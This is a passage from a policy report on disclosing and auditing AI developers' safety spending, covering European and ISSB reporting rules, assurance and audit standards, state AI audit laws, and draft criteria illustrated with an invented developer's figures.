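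Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but shareholders can lose no more than the $50 billion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $50 million. Under IFRS S1, the developer would assess only the shareholders' loss, while under the ESRS it would have to consider both amounts. The two amounts differ most for the largest accidents, including the catastrophes that AI developers say they fear most.

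IFRS S1 might still produce a safety figure indirectly. It requires companies to disclose how these risks have affected their financial performance, and a developer that spends $200 million to avoid lawsuits over misuse could reasonably include that cost. But the developer could omit the amount if it couldn't identify the effect separately. The ESRS have the same exemption because EFRAG followed IFRS S1 in writing its rule on financial effects.

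When identifying risks, companies using IFRS S1 must consider the industry standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which the ISSB now maintains. The SASB standard for software and IT services covers energy and water use, privacy, data security, the workforce, competition and service disruptions. Its metrics include the number of data breaches and hours of customer downtime. The monetary amounts it requires companies to disclose are losses from legal proceedings over privacy and anti-competitive conduct. It has no metric for spending on prevention and no topic for dangerous capabilities.

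The ISSB's climate standard, IFRS S2, requires companies to disclose the capital they deploy towards climate-related risks and opportunities. This rule defines spending by its purpose, and the ISSB could write a similar one for AI, although it would have to show that investors needed the information.

The Belgian institute notes that compliance with the revised ESRS doesn't automatically mean compliance with the ISSB standards, so a developer can't assume that one report will satisfy both.

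### When a company decides that the topic is immaterial

The European system lets a developer decide that misuse isn't material and then report nothing about it. The revised standards make this easier in some ways. Except for climate change, a company doesn't have to explain why it considers a topic immaterial. It can also work "top-down", judging whole topics without assessing every impact, unless it could reasonably expect a closer look to change the result.

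The Commission also barred companies from reporting immaterial information, except as clearly identified additional information. EFRAG had proposed only that they not be required to report it. The change was meant to make the standards easier to apply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). Under this rule, a developer that considers misuse immaterial can cite the standards as a reason to leave out its safety spending.

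A developer's assurance provider can challenge its judgment about what is material. The developer must describe how it assessed materiality, including any thresholds and how it took existing safeguards into account. It might argue that its classifiers have reduced the risk of misuse so far that misuse is no longer material. The provider could reply that this conclusion depends on the developer continuing to spend $120 million a year, which is a good reason to report the spending. The Belgian institute expects reviewers to focus on the quality of the top-down reasoning and on whether the company looked more closely at less obvious topics.

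If a company judges catastrophic risks to be immaterial, the best evidence against that judgment is its own public statements. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it tries to mitigate catastrophic risks and might fail. An assurance provider would have good reason to ask how it could then consider those risks immaterial in its European reporting. A developer that has said less in public would be harder to challenge, and limited assurance gives the provider less reason to look for evidence that the company hasn't offered.

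Supervisors provide a second check, but mainly for companies with securities listed in the EU. National market authorities review those companies' reports and can demand explanations or corrections, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates their work. Enforcement against an unlisted Irish subsidiary depends on national law. In its *Opinion on revised ESRS* (2026), ESMA advised the Commission to fix several problems that kept EFRAG's draft of the simplified standards from meeting ESMA's assessment criteria.

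Companies can postpone some disclosures during a phase-in period. According to Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards*, a company that omits a whole topical standard in this way must still disclose whether the topic is material and, if so, briefly describe its policies, actions and metrics. The phase-in rules don't list the amount spent among these minimum disclosures, so a spending figure could first appear in a later report.

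A developer can report misuse as a material risk and still keep its spending private. It can describe its classifiers at length and conclude that its spending of $200 million, or 2 percent of its costs, isn't "significant", a word for which the standard sets no threshold. The assurance provider could point out that $200 million is 40 percent of the developer's operating profit, but the developer could defend comparing it with costs instead.

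## Assurance engagements other than the financial audit

A developer can have its safety figures checked without a new law by hiring an independent practitioner, usually an accountant, to examine a claim and publish a conclusion about it. This is called an assurance engagement, and the main international standard for claims outside the accounts is the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The standard's examples include sustainability performance, compliance with a law and value for money. The standard could also cover Anthropic's statement that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety.

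### The parties and the claim

An assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what the claim describes, the practitioner examines the claim, and the intended users read the result. For a safety spending figure, the developer would be the responsible party and would usually also calculate the figure and pay the practitioner. The users might be investors, customers or the general public. When the possible users are that broad a group, the practitioner can limit the intended users to major groups with significant common interests.

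The standard distinguishes the subject from the claim about it. In Anthropic's case, the subject is a week of research computing, and the claim is the 6 percent figure. The criteria are the rules for deriving the claim from the subject, such as counting a job as capability work when it serves safety and capability equally. Different criteria can produce different claims about the same subject. The IAASB's example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases.

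### When a practitioner has to refuse

Before accepting the work, the practitioner must establish that several preconditions hold:

- The parties have suitable roles.
- The subject is identifiable, and people can measure it consistently.
- The criteria are suitable, and the intended users can see them.
- The practitioner expects to get enough evidence.
- The conclusion will appear in a written report.
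- The engagement has a rational purpose.

The last condition, that the engagement has a rational purpose, is meant to stop companies from hiring a respected practitioner to lend credibility to a doubtful claim. The practitioner considers who chose the criteria, what the company wants to exclude, and whether it plans to use the practitioner's name inappropriately. An engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria. A developer that wrote its own definition of safety spending without consulting anyone would find it harder to meet this condition.

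If a precondition is missing and the developer can't fix the problem, the practitioner must turn down the work as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it. In that case, the practitioner can't claim to have followed the standard. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so the developer can't get around unsuitable criteria by asking for the lower level.

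The developer can instead narrow its claim to the part of its safety work for which it has suitable criteria. The practitioner can then examine that part and make clear that the conclusion doesn't cover the rest. This would suit the invented developer from earlier sections, which spends $430 million on dedicated safety work and has trouble dividing the cost of post-training. The practitioner would still have to consider whether the part misleads readers about the whole, for example because the developer chose only its most impressive programmes.

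### "We spent $1.35 billion on safety"

Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The invented developer's larger figure, which includes half of its $1 billion post-training cost, is a good test of these qualities.

Relevance is the easiest to satisfy, because the figure only has to help the intended users make decisions. An investor could use the $1.35 billion figure to forecast costs, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know what the developer gives up for safety, since most of the post-training would have happened anyway.

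Complete criteria produce information that omits nothing likely to affect users' decisions. The claim fails this test because it leaves out the post-training share and the change in method since the previous year. Wording that followed the SEC's guidance on metrics would fix both omissions.

Criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. "Spending on safety" isn't a reliable criterion, because the same books gave totals from $430 million to $1.85 billion. A rule to count exactly half of post-training would help, because everyone who applied it would get $500 million, but a rule to count "a reasonable share" wouldn't help much. It's a little perverse that a crude fixed share is more reliable than a careful estimate of what the training was for.

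But a fixed share can fail to be neutral. If the developer chose one half because it produced an impressive total, the criteria are biased, however consistently people apply them. Anthropic's rule on ties makes the safety share smaller. Strictly speaking, that is also a bias, but the standard calls for freedom from bias "as appropriate in the engagement circumstances". A practitioner could probably accept the rule if Anthropic presented the result as a minimum.

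Understandability depends on what readers take "safety" to mean. Journalists described Anthropic's 6 percent as both safety work and "safety monitoring", so even attentive readers can misunderstand such a label. Many people would assume that the $1.35 billion is for dedicated safety work.

A claim of $430 million, with a published list of the teams, computing and evaluations behind it, could probably pass on all five. The larger figure might pass if the developer showed the post-training share on its own line and explained it. The practitioner would have little help in judging this. Criteria set by law, or by a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, are normally presumed suitable, but none exist for safety spending. When a company develops its own criteria, the IAASB considers it desirable for users to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes.

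### How the two levels of assurance differ

Suppose a developer claims that 6 percent of its research computing for the year went to safety. The practitioner first considers where the claim could be wrong. Staff might have labelled product work as safety work, or the computing log might omit a data centre. The practitioner also sets a materiality threshold, which is the same for both levels of assurance because it depends on what users need to know, not on how much work the practitioner does.

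| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the figure | Consider how staff produced it and where errors are likely | Assess the risks of error, and evaluate the relevant controls and whether staff have put them into practice |
| Testing controls | Often none | Required if the practitioner relies on the controls or can't get enough evidence otherwise |
| Comparing data | Check that the quarterly share moves in a plausible direction | Predict the monthly share precisely enough to reveal a material error |
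| Examining jobs | Few or none | A larger selection, traced to the code, the owner and the supplier's bill |
| Explaining an odd result | Staff's answers may be enough | Staff's answers usually need other evidence to support them |
| Conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error | The claim is "in all material respects, fairly stated" |

The examples in the table are specific to this claim, and practitioners have wide discretion over the details. Limited assurance can range from just above trivial to just below reasonable assurance. The practitioner must therefore summarise the work in the report and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. If the work suggests the figure may be materially wrong, the practitioner must investigate further, even in a limited assurance engagement.

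Testing more jobs makes a practitioner more likely to find mistakes. If staff mislabelled 5 percent of all jobs, a practitioner who examines 60 jobs at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. With 15 jobs, the chance is 54 percent. The standard doesn't prescribe either sample size, and finding one mistake isn't enough to estimate how many there are.

The practitioner can also issue a modified conclusion. If the dedicated costs are sound but the post-training share isn't, the practitioner could support the total "except for" that share. If the errors affect the whole figure, the practitioner concludes that the claim is wrong. If the developer can't produce its computing logs, the practitioner may decline to give any conclusion. The developer can't then switch to limited assurance, because a lack of evidence isn't an acceptable reason for the change.

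A practitioner can't report with a symbol alone. If a developer put an "independently assured" badge on its safety page, the written report would also have to be readily available, for example through a link.

### Dollar amounts and the audit of a single item

ISAE 3000 excludes audits and reviews of historical financial information, which it defines as information in financial terms that comes primarily from a company's accounting system and concerns past events. The $430 million fits that definition if the developer added it up from payroll codes and invoices, but a share of computing hours doesn't. The $1.35 billion is harder to classify, because the post-training cost comes from the ledger but the decision to count half of it does not.

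To have a dollar amount audited, the developer could ask for an audit of one item in its accounts under the IAASB's *ISA 805 (Revised)* or the PCAOB's *AS 3305*. The problem of criteria would remain, because the international auditing standards list the same five qualities for an acceptable accounting framework.

The main advantage of this kind of audit is its lower materiality threshold. In an ordinary audit, a threshold of one percent of the invented developer's total costs would be $100 million, so the auditor might not look for a $50 million error in the safety figure. Under AS 3305, the auditor must set the threshold for the item itself, and one percent of the $430 million safety figure is $4.3 million. The PCAOB notes that such an audit is usually more extensive than the work done on the same item in a full audit, so it would also cost more for each dollar examined.

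Safari Books Online's *AU-C 805 Special Considerations*, a guide to the corresponding standard for US companies outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction, explains that an audited item includes its related notes, which ordinarily summarise the accounting policies. Readers would therefore see how the developer defines a safety cost as well as the amount.

US GAAP doesn't define a safety cost. AS 3305 recognises some other accounting bases, but a company's own basis must have substantial support and apply to all material items in its financial statements, so a policy for one line of spending wouldn't qualify.

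A contract can supply the definition instead. In one of the PCAOB's sample reports, a shop pays rent based on its gross sales, and the auditor gives an opinion on the sales "as defined in the lease agreement". In another, a manufacturer pays royalties on the engines it produces. It deducts engines scrapped during production but not faulty engines that customers returned, and the auditor describes this interpretation in the report. An investor could likewise sign a contract that requires a developer to spend $400 million a year on safety and defines what counts as safety spending. The auditor could then give an opinion on the amount and describe how the developer had treated post-training, but only the developer and the investor could use the report.

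Regulators can also ask for an auditor's opinion on a single number. PCAOB's *AI 24* ("AI" here stands for auditing interpretation) includes sample wording for auditors who give a separate opinion on an insurer's loss reserves to comply with a regulatory instruction. Loss reserves, which are estimates of future claims, are in some ways harder to judge than past safety spending, but insurers and their regulators have a long-established idea of what a loss reserve is.

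### Other kinds of engagement

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the attestation standards for US accountants outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction. An examination under AT-C 205 gives reasonable assurance and a review under AT-C 210 gives limited assurance, much as under ISAE 3000. Unlike ISAE 3000, the AICPA standards don't allow a review of internal controls or of compliance with a law, so those subjects require an examination or a list of agreed checks.

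The audit industry's Center for Audit Quality told the PCAOB that companies, customers and investors all use reports under the AICPA's standards, often voluntarily (CAQ, 2022). One common type, the SOC 2 report, covers a service provider's controls over matters such as security. OpenAI and Anthropic have both obtained SOC 2 reports because business customers ask for them. A SOC 2 report may show that access controls worked for a year, but it doesn't give their cost.

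Agreed-upon procedures, under ISRS 4400 or AT-C 215, do not require a definition of safety spending. The developer and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner reports what each one found without drawing an overall conclusion. For example, the practitioner might select 50 payments that the developer coded as safety costs and report that 48 had an invoice naming a safety project. A developer could commission this now, but it would choose the questions, and it might describe the result in a press release as independent verification of its safety budget.

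Sustainability information will soon have its own assurance standard, ISSA 5000. According to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), it applies to reporting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, which means 2027 for a company that reports by calendar year. IESBA, the international body that writes accountants' ethics rules, notes that ISAE 3000 will then no longer apply to sustainability assurance in jurisdictions that use the IAASB's standards. BDO's *Final pronouncement of International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 is published* explains that practitioners who aren't accountants can also use the new standard.

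A developer that discloses three safety figures could therefore need a different assurance standard for each. ISSA 5000 would apply to a sustainability statement that reported spending $200 million on preventing misuse, ISAE 3000 would apply to a blog post that reported the share of computing used for safety, and ISA 805 would apply to a separate schedule of dedicated safety costs.

| Standard | What it covers | Conclusion | Who may rely on it | Main weakness for a safety figure |
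|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 | Most claims other than past financial information | Reasonable or limited assurance | The intended users, who may include the public | The developer may have written the criteria |
| ISA 805 and AS 3305 | One item from the accounts | An audit opinion | Depends on the definition; under AS 3305, only the parties if a contract supplies it | GAAP has no definition of a safety cost |
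| AT-C 205 | Similar claims, under US rules | Reasonable assurance | General readers, unless the report restricts its use | The same problem of criteria as ISAE 3000 |
| AT-C 210 | Similar claims, except compliance and internal controls | Limited assurance | The same | Less evidence |
| ISRS 4400 and AT-C 215 | Checks agreed with the client | Findings only | Those who find the checks useful, subject to any restriction | Readers must decide whether the checks were enough |
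| ISSA 5000 | Sustainability information | Reasonable or limited assurance | Users of the sustainability report | The developer may have left spending out of the report |

### Whether assurance makes figures more accurate

The effect of assurance on accuracy is difficult to measure because researchers rarely know the true figures. Some study corrections instead. In *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality* (2018), Ballou, Chen and colleagues found that companies with assured reports were more likely to restate figures from earlier reports. This suggests that practitioners find errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But a company that pays for assurance may also be more willing to admit its mistakes.

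*Assurance on Sustainability Reports* (Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua, 2009) examined 2,113 companies in 31 countries that published sustainability reports between 2002 and 2004, and found that those with a greater need to appear credible were more likely to have their reports assured. If AI developers behave the same way, those that attract the most suspicion might buy assurance first, and we would learn little from simply comparing assured and unassured figures.

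There is even less direct evidence on how many errors limited assurance misses. A company normally buys either limited or reasonable assurance for a given figure, so researchers can't compare the errors each would catch. Experiments have mostly measured readers' confidence, which can be high even when a figure is wrong. In *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (2009), Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart found that MBA students placed more confidence in a sustainability report when a large accounting firm had given reasonable assurance.

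Reasonable assurance also depends on how well practitioners do the work. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39 percent of the audits inspected in 2024. The inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, financial audits have detailed standards and a regulator that checks the auditors' files, and an engagement on a safety figure would usually have neither.

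### Who pays, and who understands the work

The best evidence on how auditors' payment affects their reports comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. Under the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements found that 59 percent did.

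For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. A plant that fails a pollution audit faces penalties, while a developer that reports low safety spending faces mainly embarrassment. But auditors face a similar temptation in both cases, because a client that dislikes their findings can hire someone else.

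ISAE 3000 deals with the practitioner's independence through ethics rules. They cover the size of the fee relative to the firm's other income, fees that depend on the result, financial interests in the client, other services to the client and long personal relationships. The standard also allows someone other than the developer to hire the practitioner, such as a legislature or the intended users. A group of investors could therefore choose and pay the practitioner if the developer agreed to open its records.

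Large accounting firms also do business with AI developers. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. A firm can buy a product on ordinary terms without compromising its independence, but reselling it is a much closer relationship, and a reseller would probably have to decline to assure the developer's safety figures.

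Accountants would also need help from technical specialists to decide whether a training job made a model safer or only better at following paying customers' instructions. ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity, understand enough of the field to judge the work, and ask an outside specialist about interests and relationships that could affect objectivity. The practitioner remains solely responsible for the conclusion.

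Finding an objective specialist could be harder than finding a competent one. People who know how to classify frontier research often have worked for a developer, own its shares or hope to work there. From December 15, 2026, amendments by the IAASB (2026) will align ISAE 3000 and other standards with new ethics provisions on outside experts. Under those provisions, an accountant who concludes that an expert isn't competent or objective can't use the expert's work. The evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed might have the right knowledge, but the practitioner would have to assess their ties to Anthropic before relying on their classifications.

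### What the safety audits of 2026 examine

New laws and agreements made "audit" a common word in AI policy in 2026, but these audits concern what developers do to control risks. The loosest is in the White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Spending isn't among the reported elements, although an auditor examining internal controls might well ask whether the people running them have enough resources.

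California's new law regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some requirements.

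The 2025 version of the California Assembly's *AB 1405* didn't make spending part of an audit either. It defined a covered audit as an audit of an AI system or model that a state statute requires an independent auditor to perform, so an accountant who checked only a developer's safety costs wouldn't be conducting one.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires an annual independent audit of large developers from January 1, 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million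 for later ones. The developer must hire the independent auditor itself.

The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the safety framework that the developer must write, publish and follow. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines this framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the framework's subjects as risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company, and does not include spending.

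Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for biological risks before release. The developer spends $80 million on evaluations one year and $40 million the next, but runs all the promised tests in both years. It could pass an audit of compliance with the framework both times, and the result wouldn't show whether the cheaper tests were more efficient or just less thorough. A cost audit would confirm the amounts spent, but not whether the developer ran the tests.

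A developer could bring spending into the Illinois audit by including a spending commitment in its framework. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following year, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never received that share. If a developer made such a promise in its framework after the Illinois requirements take effect, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the computing records. The developer's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep a specific figure out of the framework.

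## What an audited safety-spending line would require

A developer could start work now on an audited figure for safety spending, using the kinds of records that large companies already keep. It would first need written criteria, because an auditor can only test a figure against a rule. The example below illustrates the remaining steps using the invented developer from earlier sections, which has total costs of $10 billion and an operating profit of $500 million.

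### Draft criteria

Seven rules would be enough, and they are short enough to print beside the figure:

1. A safety cost is a cost the developer incurs to find, prevent or limit serious harm to people from its AI systems, including harm from misuse and loss of control.
2. The developer counts alignment and interpretability research, dangerous-capability evaluations, misuse classifiers and information security in full, and shows each on its own line.
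3. It leaves out lobbying, product quality, fraud prevention, studies of AI's economic effects, and revenue lost through delays.
4. It assigns pay by recorded time and computing by recorded hours, priced at the year's average cost per hour. It adds no share of head-office costs.
5. For post-training and any other joint cost, it states the whole cost and counts a share only if a recorded measure supports that share. Otherwise it counts nothing.
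6. It shows which expense caption contains each amount and reconciles the amounts to the income statement.
7. If it changes a rule or a measure, it explains why and recalculates the earlier years it presents.

Rule 2 counts security spending generously, but an estimate of only the incremental amount would be harder to check, and a reader who objects can subtract the security line. Rule 4 stops the developer from pricing safety computing at the higher short-term rate. Rule 6 bases the figure on expense, so the developer counts capitalised software only as it writes off the cost.

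Rule 5 is the most contestable. Paid reviewers in post-training spend half their time on safety examples, so the developer counts half of its $1 billion post-training cost as safety spending. But much of that cost is computing, and reviewers' time is an odd basis for dividing a computing bill. A stricter rule would count only half of the reviewers' pay.

US GAAP already has a joint-cost rule of this type for charities. Suppose a charity posts a leaflet that explains how to recognise a stroke and also asks for money. It may divide the cost between its health programme and fundraising only if the leaflet's purpose, audience and content all pass set tests. Otherwise it must report the whole cost as fundraising, the category donors like least. A charity that divides the cost must disclose the amounts it allocated. Auditors check these splits every year, but an AI developer's would be harder to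 check because interpreting the contents of a training run takes an expert, whereas anyone can read a leaflet.

### Records, controls and tests

The developer has to label a cost when the work starts, because labels that staff add at the end of the year depend on memory and are easy to adjust. Suppose a researcher wants to study how a model stores knowledge about dangerous viruses. She files a short description of the project, including its purpose and where the results will go. Someone in finance whose bonus doesn't depend on the safety total then assigns a project code, and the team's time, computing and invoices carry that code.

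| Record | The developer's control | The auditor's test |
|---|---|---|
| Project codes | Finance approves each new code and every later change | Read project descriptions, and look for codes that changed shortly before the year end |
| Staff time | Employees record their time each month and managers approve it | Compare a sample with work logs and interviews, then recalculate the pay |
| Compute job tags | The scheduling software rejects any job without a code | Match total tagged hours to suppliers' bills, and have a specialist examine a sample of jobs |
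| Invoices from outside testers | The manager who ordered the tests confirms delivery | Trace payments to contracts and test reports |
| Reviewers' time in post-training | The rating software logs minutes per example against a fixed list of safety topics | Recalculate the share, and classify a sample of examples independently |

The auditor can test the whole computing log as well as a sample of it. If suppliers billed for 500 million chip-hours and the tags cover only 470 million, the other 30 million have no recorded purpose, and the developer can't count them as safety work. The PCAOB has updated its standards for audit procedures that use software to analyse electronic information. One aim was to reduce the risk that auditors who use such tools issue a report without enough evidence (Federal Register, 2024). That risk applies here because software can confirm that every job has a tag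 without showing that any of the tags are correct.

To check the tags, a specialist would look at what each job trained, which data it used and how the team measured success. If the team's only measure was a score on coding tests, the safety tag is wrong. The specialist could also check whether the resulting model went into a product. The auditor would take most of the sample from jobs tagged as safety, because a developer is more likely to overstate its safety spending than understate it.

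Staff time is the weakest of these records. A researcher who fills in a monthly form may not remember how she divided a week between two projects, and her manager probably won't know either. Classifying staff by team is cheaper and easier to audit, but it ignores differences in what team members work on.

### An error of $60 million

Suppose that in December, staff reclassify as safety research several projects that cost $60 million and improve the model's coding. The projects were already counted under research and development, so that line stays at $7 billion and operating profit stays at $500 million. The income statement is still correct, so an auditor doing an ordinary audit has little reason to look for the change. But the safety total rises from $1.35 billion to $1.41 billion, an error equal to 4.4 percent of the correct total and 14 percent of the $430 million spent on dedicated safety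 work.

Whether an auditor would treat the error as material depends on the threshold.

| Basis for the threshold | Amount | Is $60 million above it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of total costs | $100 million | No |
| 5 percent of profit before tax (taken here as $500 million) | $25 million | Yes, but profit isn't wrong |
| 5 percent of the safety total | $67.5 million | No |
| 5 percent of dedicated safety work | $21.5 million | Yes |
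| 1 percent of the safety total | $13.5 million | Yes |

A conventional rule of thumb sets materiality at five percent of profit before tax. *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, which examined the materiality amounts auditors reported to PCAOB inspectors, found that auditors don't seem to apply such rules mechanically. Their thresholds vary with the client's income, revenue, assets and performance. None of those measures relates to the safety total, so the safety-spending line needs its own threshold.

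Auditors can already set a lower materiality level for safety spending than for the accounts as a whole. Paragraph .07 of PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires a separate level for any account or disclosure in which smaller errors would probably influence a reasonable investor. PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* also requires auditors to judge uncorrected errors against both the specific disclosure they affect and the accounts as a whole. But an auditor who thinks investors don't care about safety spending doesn't have to set the lower level. If a regulator or a contract adopted the criteria, it would be better for the criteria to fix the level at 1 percent of total safety spending.

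The lower threshold requires more work. Suppose the auditor picks dollars at random from the safety total, traces each one to its project and finds no errors. About 60 selections would give 95 percent confidence that errors are below 5 percent of the total, but the same confidence that they are below 1 percent would take about 300. Even 60 selections would have a 93 percent chance of including a dollar from one of the recoded projects. But with a threshold of $67.5 million, an auditor who found the $60 million error could let the developer leave it uncorrected.

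### A sample note and conclusion

The developer's note for 2027 could contain this table, in millions of dollars. How security costs are split and the totals for the three smaller captions are new assumptions.

| | Cost of revenue | Sales and marketing | Research and development | General and administrative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research staff | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Computing for safety research | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
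| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Misuse classifiers | 85 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Information security | 90 | 0 | 150 | 60 | 300 |
| Half of post-training | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Safety spending | 175 | 15 | 1,100 | 60 | 1,350 |
| All other costs | 1,625 | 685 | 5,900 | 440 | 8,650 |
| Total on the income statement | 1,800 | 700 | 7,000 | 500 | 10,000 |

The text below the table would explain last year's different method, as in the earlier sample for management's discussion, and could also read:

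> "Safety spending is what we spend to find, prevent or limit serious harm to people from our AI systems. It includes all our information security costs, some of which we would incur in any case. Post-training cost $1 billion, and we count half of it because paid reviewers spent half their time on safety examples. We leave out lobbying and revenue lost through delayed releases."

A reader who thinks post-training and security are business costs can subtract both and get $550 million. The last row also stops the developer from counting a cost twice under different captions, because everything has to add up to the $10 billion on the income statement.

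FASB or the SEC would have to adopt criteria before this table could go into the audited notes. Until then, the developer could publish the same table as a separate schedule and commission an assurance engagement on it. A practitioner who gave reasonable assurance might conclude:

> "In our opinion, the schedule presents the developer's safety spending for 2027, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria published with it. We used a materiality threshold of $13.5 million. The criteria count half of post-training cost as safety spending, though other shares could also be reasonable. We did not assess whether the spending made the developer's systems safer."

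The full report would also describe the practitioner's work and responsibilities. If the practitioner had found the recoded projects and the developer had refused to correct the total, the opinion would include the words "except for $60 million of work to improve coding, which the criteria exclude".

### The SEC's note on severe weather

The closest American precedent for such a note is the note on severe-weather costs in the SEC's climate rule, *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures for Investors* (2024). Like the draft criteria, the rule, which freewritings.law's *Regulation S-X Disclosure Requirements* (2024) reprints, required a company to say which income statement lines contained the costs, describe its main assumptions and judgments, and report insurance payments and other recoveries separately instead of subtracting them from the costs.

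The rule required a company to disclose weather-related expenses and losses if they reached 1 percent of its profit or loss before tax, unless they came to less than $100,000. For capitalised costs, the threshold was 1 percent of shareholders' equity, with a minimum of $500,000. At the invented developer, 1 percent of profit is $5 million, so a similar rule for safety would easily apply to it.

A threshold based on profit can give strange results, though. Grannis, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *SEC’s Final Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, point out that companies with small profits would have to disclose far more often than companies with large losses. Settling an unrelated lawsuit could reduce a company's profit enough to trigger disclosure of an ordinary storm. A large loss can also set the threshold too high. One percent of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026,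 which came mostly from revalued notes, is $807 million, more than twice the rough estimate of $356 million for its safety computing in the same period. An AI developer's total costs would be a steadier base for the threshold.

Under the rule's attribution test, a company counted the full amount of any cost in which severe weather was a "significant contributing factor". In the SEC's example, a company whose factory roof is damaged by a tornado would report the full repair bill even if the roof had other problems. Deloitte's *Comprehensive Analysis of the SEC’s Landmark Climate Disclosure Rule* explains that companies didn't have to estimate how much of a cost was due to the weather. But they still had to decide whether the weather was a significant factor. Grannis and colleagues describe a company that has to buy parts elsewhere at double the price because its supplier delivers late. The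 company might need to ask the supplier whether a storm caused the delay, and the auditor would then have to evaluate the answer.

The test works much worse for safety than for storms, because safety is a significant factor in nearly everything a careful developer does to a model, including all of its post-training. The company and its auditor can both observe a storm, but whether a cost counts as a safety cost depends on why the company spent the money.

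The rule's history suggests that the difference between repair and prevention matters. The SEC's first proposal, in 2022, would also have required companies to report in the audited note what they spent to reduce climate risks, which is much closer to safety spending than a repair bill is. After many companies objected to the difficulty and cost, the SEC instead required them to discuss material spending of that kind in the unaudited narrative.

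Many commenters also objected to the 1 percent thresholds. They wanted disclosure only of material costs, or else a threshold of 5 or 10 percent. The SEC replied that a fixed 1 percent threshold was clearer, made underreporting less likely and produced more consistent disclosures. In its 2026 proposal to withdraw the rule, however, the SEC argues that the thresholds would lead to immaterial disclosures and that the rule wrongly puts one type of risk above all others. It adds that companies' figures would be hard to compare because their methods and judgments would differ. All of these arguments would apply to a safety note.

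The rule never took effect, so no company has had to prepare the note and no auditor has had to test one under the rule. The SEC approved it 3–2 on March 6, 2024 and suspended it four weeks later because of lawsuits. The SEC stopped defending the rule in court in March 2025 and proposed to rescind it in May 2026. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 19,000 comments, mostly form letters, and that on August 31 the SEC told the court it was still reviewing them.

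The SEC now also claims it had no legal authority to adopt the rule, partly because Congress hadn't asked for it and the agency has no expertise in climate. It would presumably take the same view of AI safety. A requirement to report safety spending in audited accounts is therefore more likely to come from Congress or FASB.

### What the research tax credit shows

Companies have more experience with the US research tax credit, which Congress introduced in 1981. A company can reduce its federal income tax by a fraction of what it spends on qualifying research in the United States. It can count researchers' pay, supplies, rented computers and usually 65 percent of what it pays contractors. The research must use experimentation to try to resolve a technical uncertainty. Companies claiming the credit therefore have to document costs by purpose, much as the draft criteria require, and many do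 so every year.

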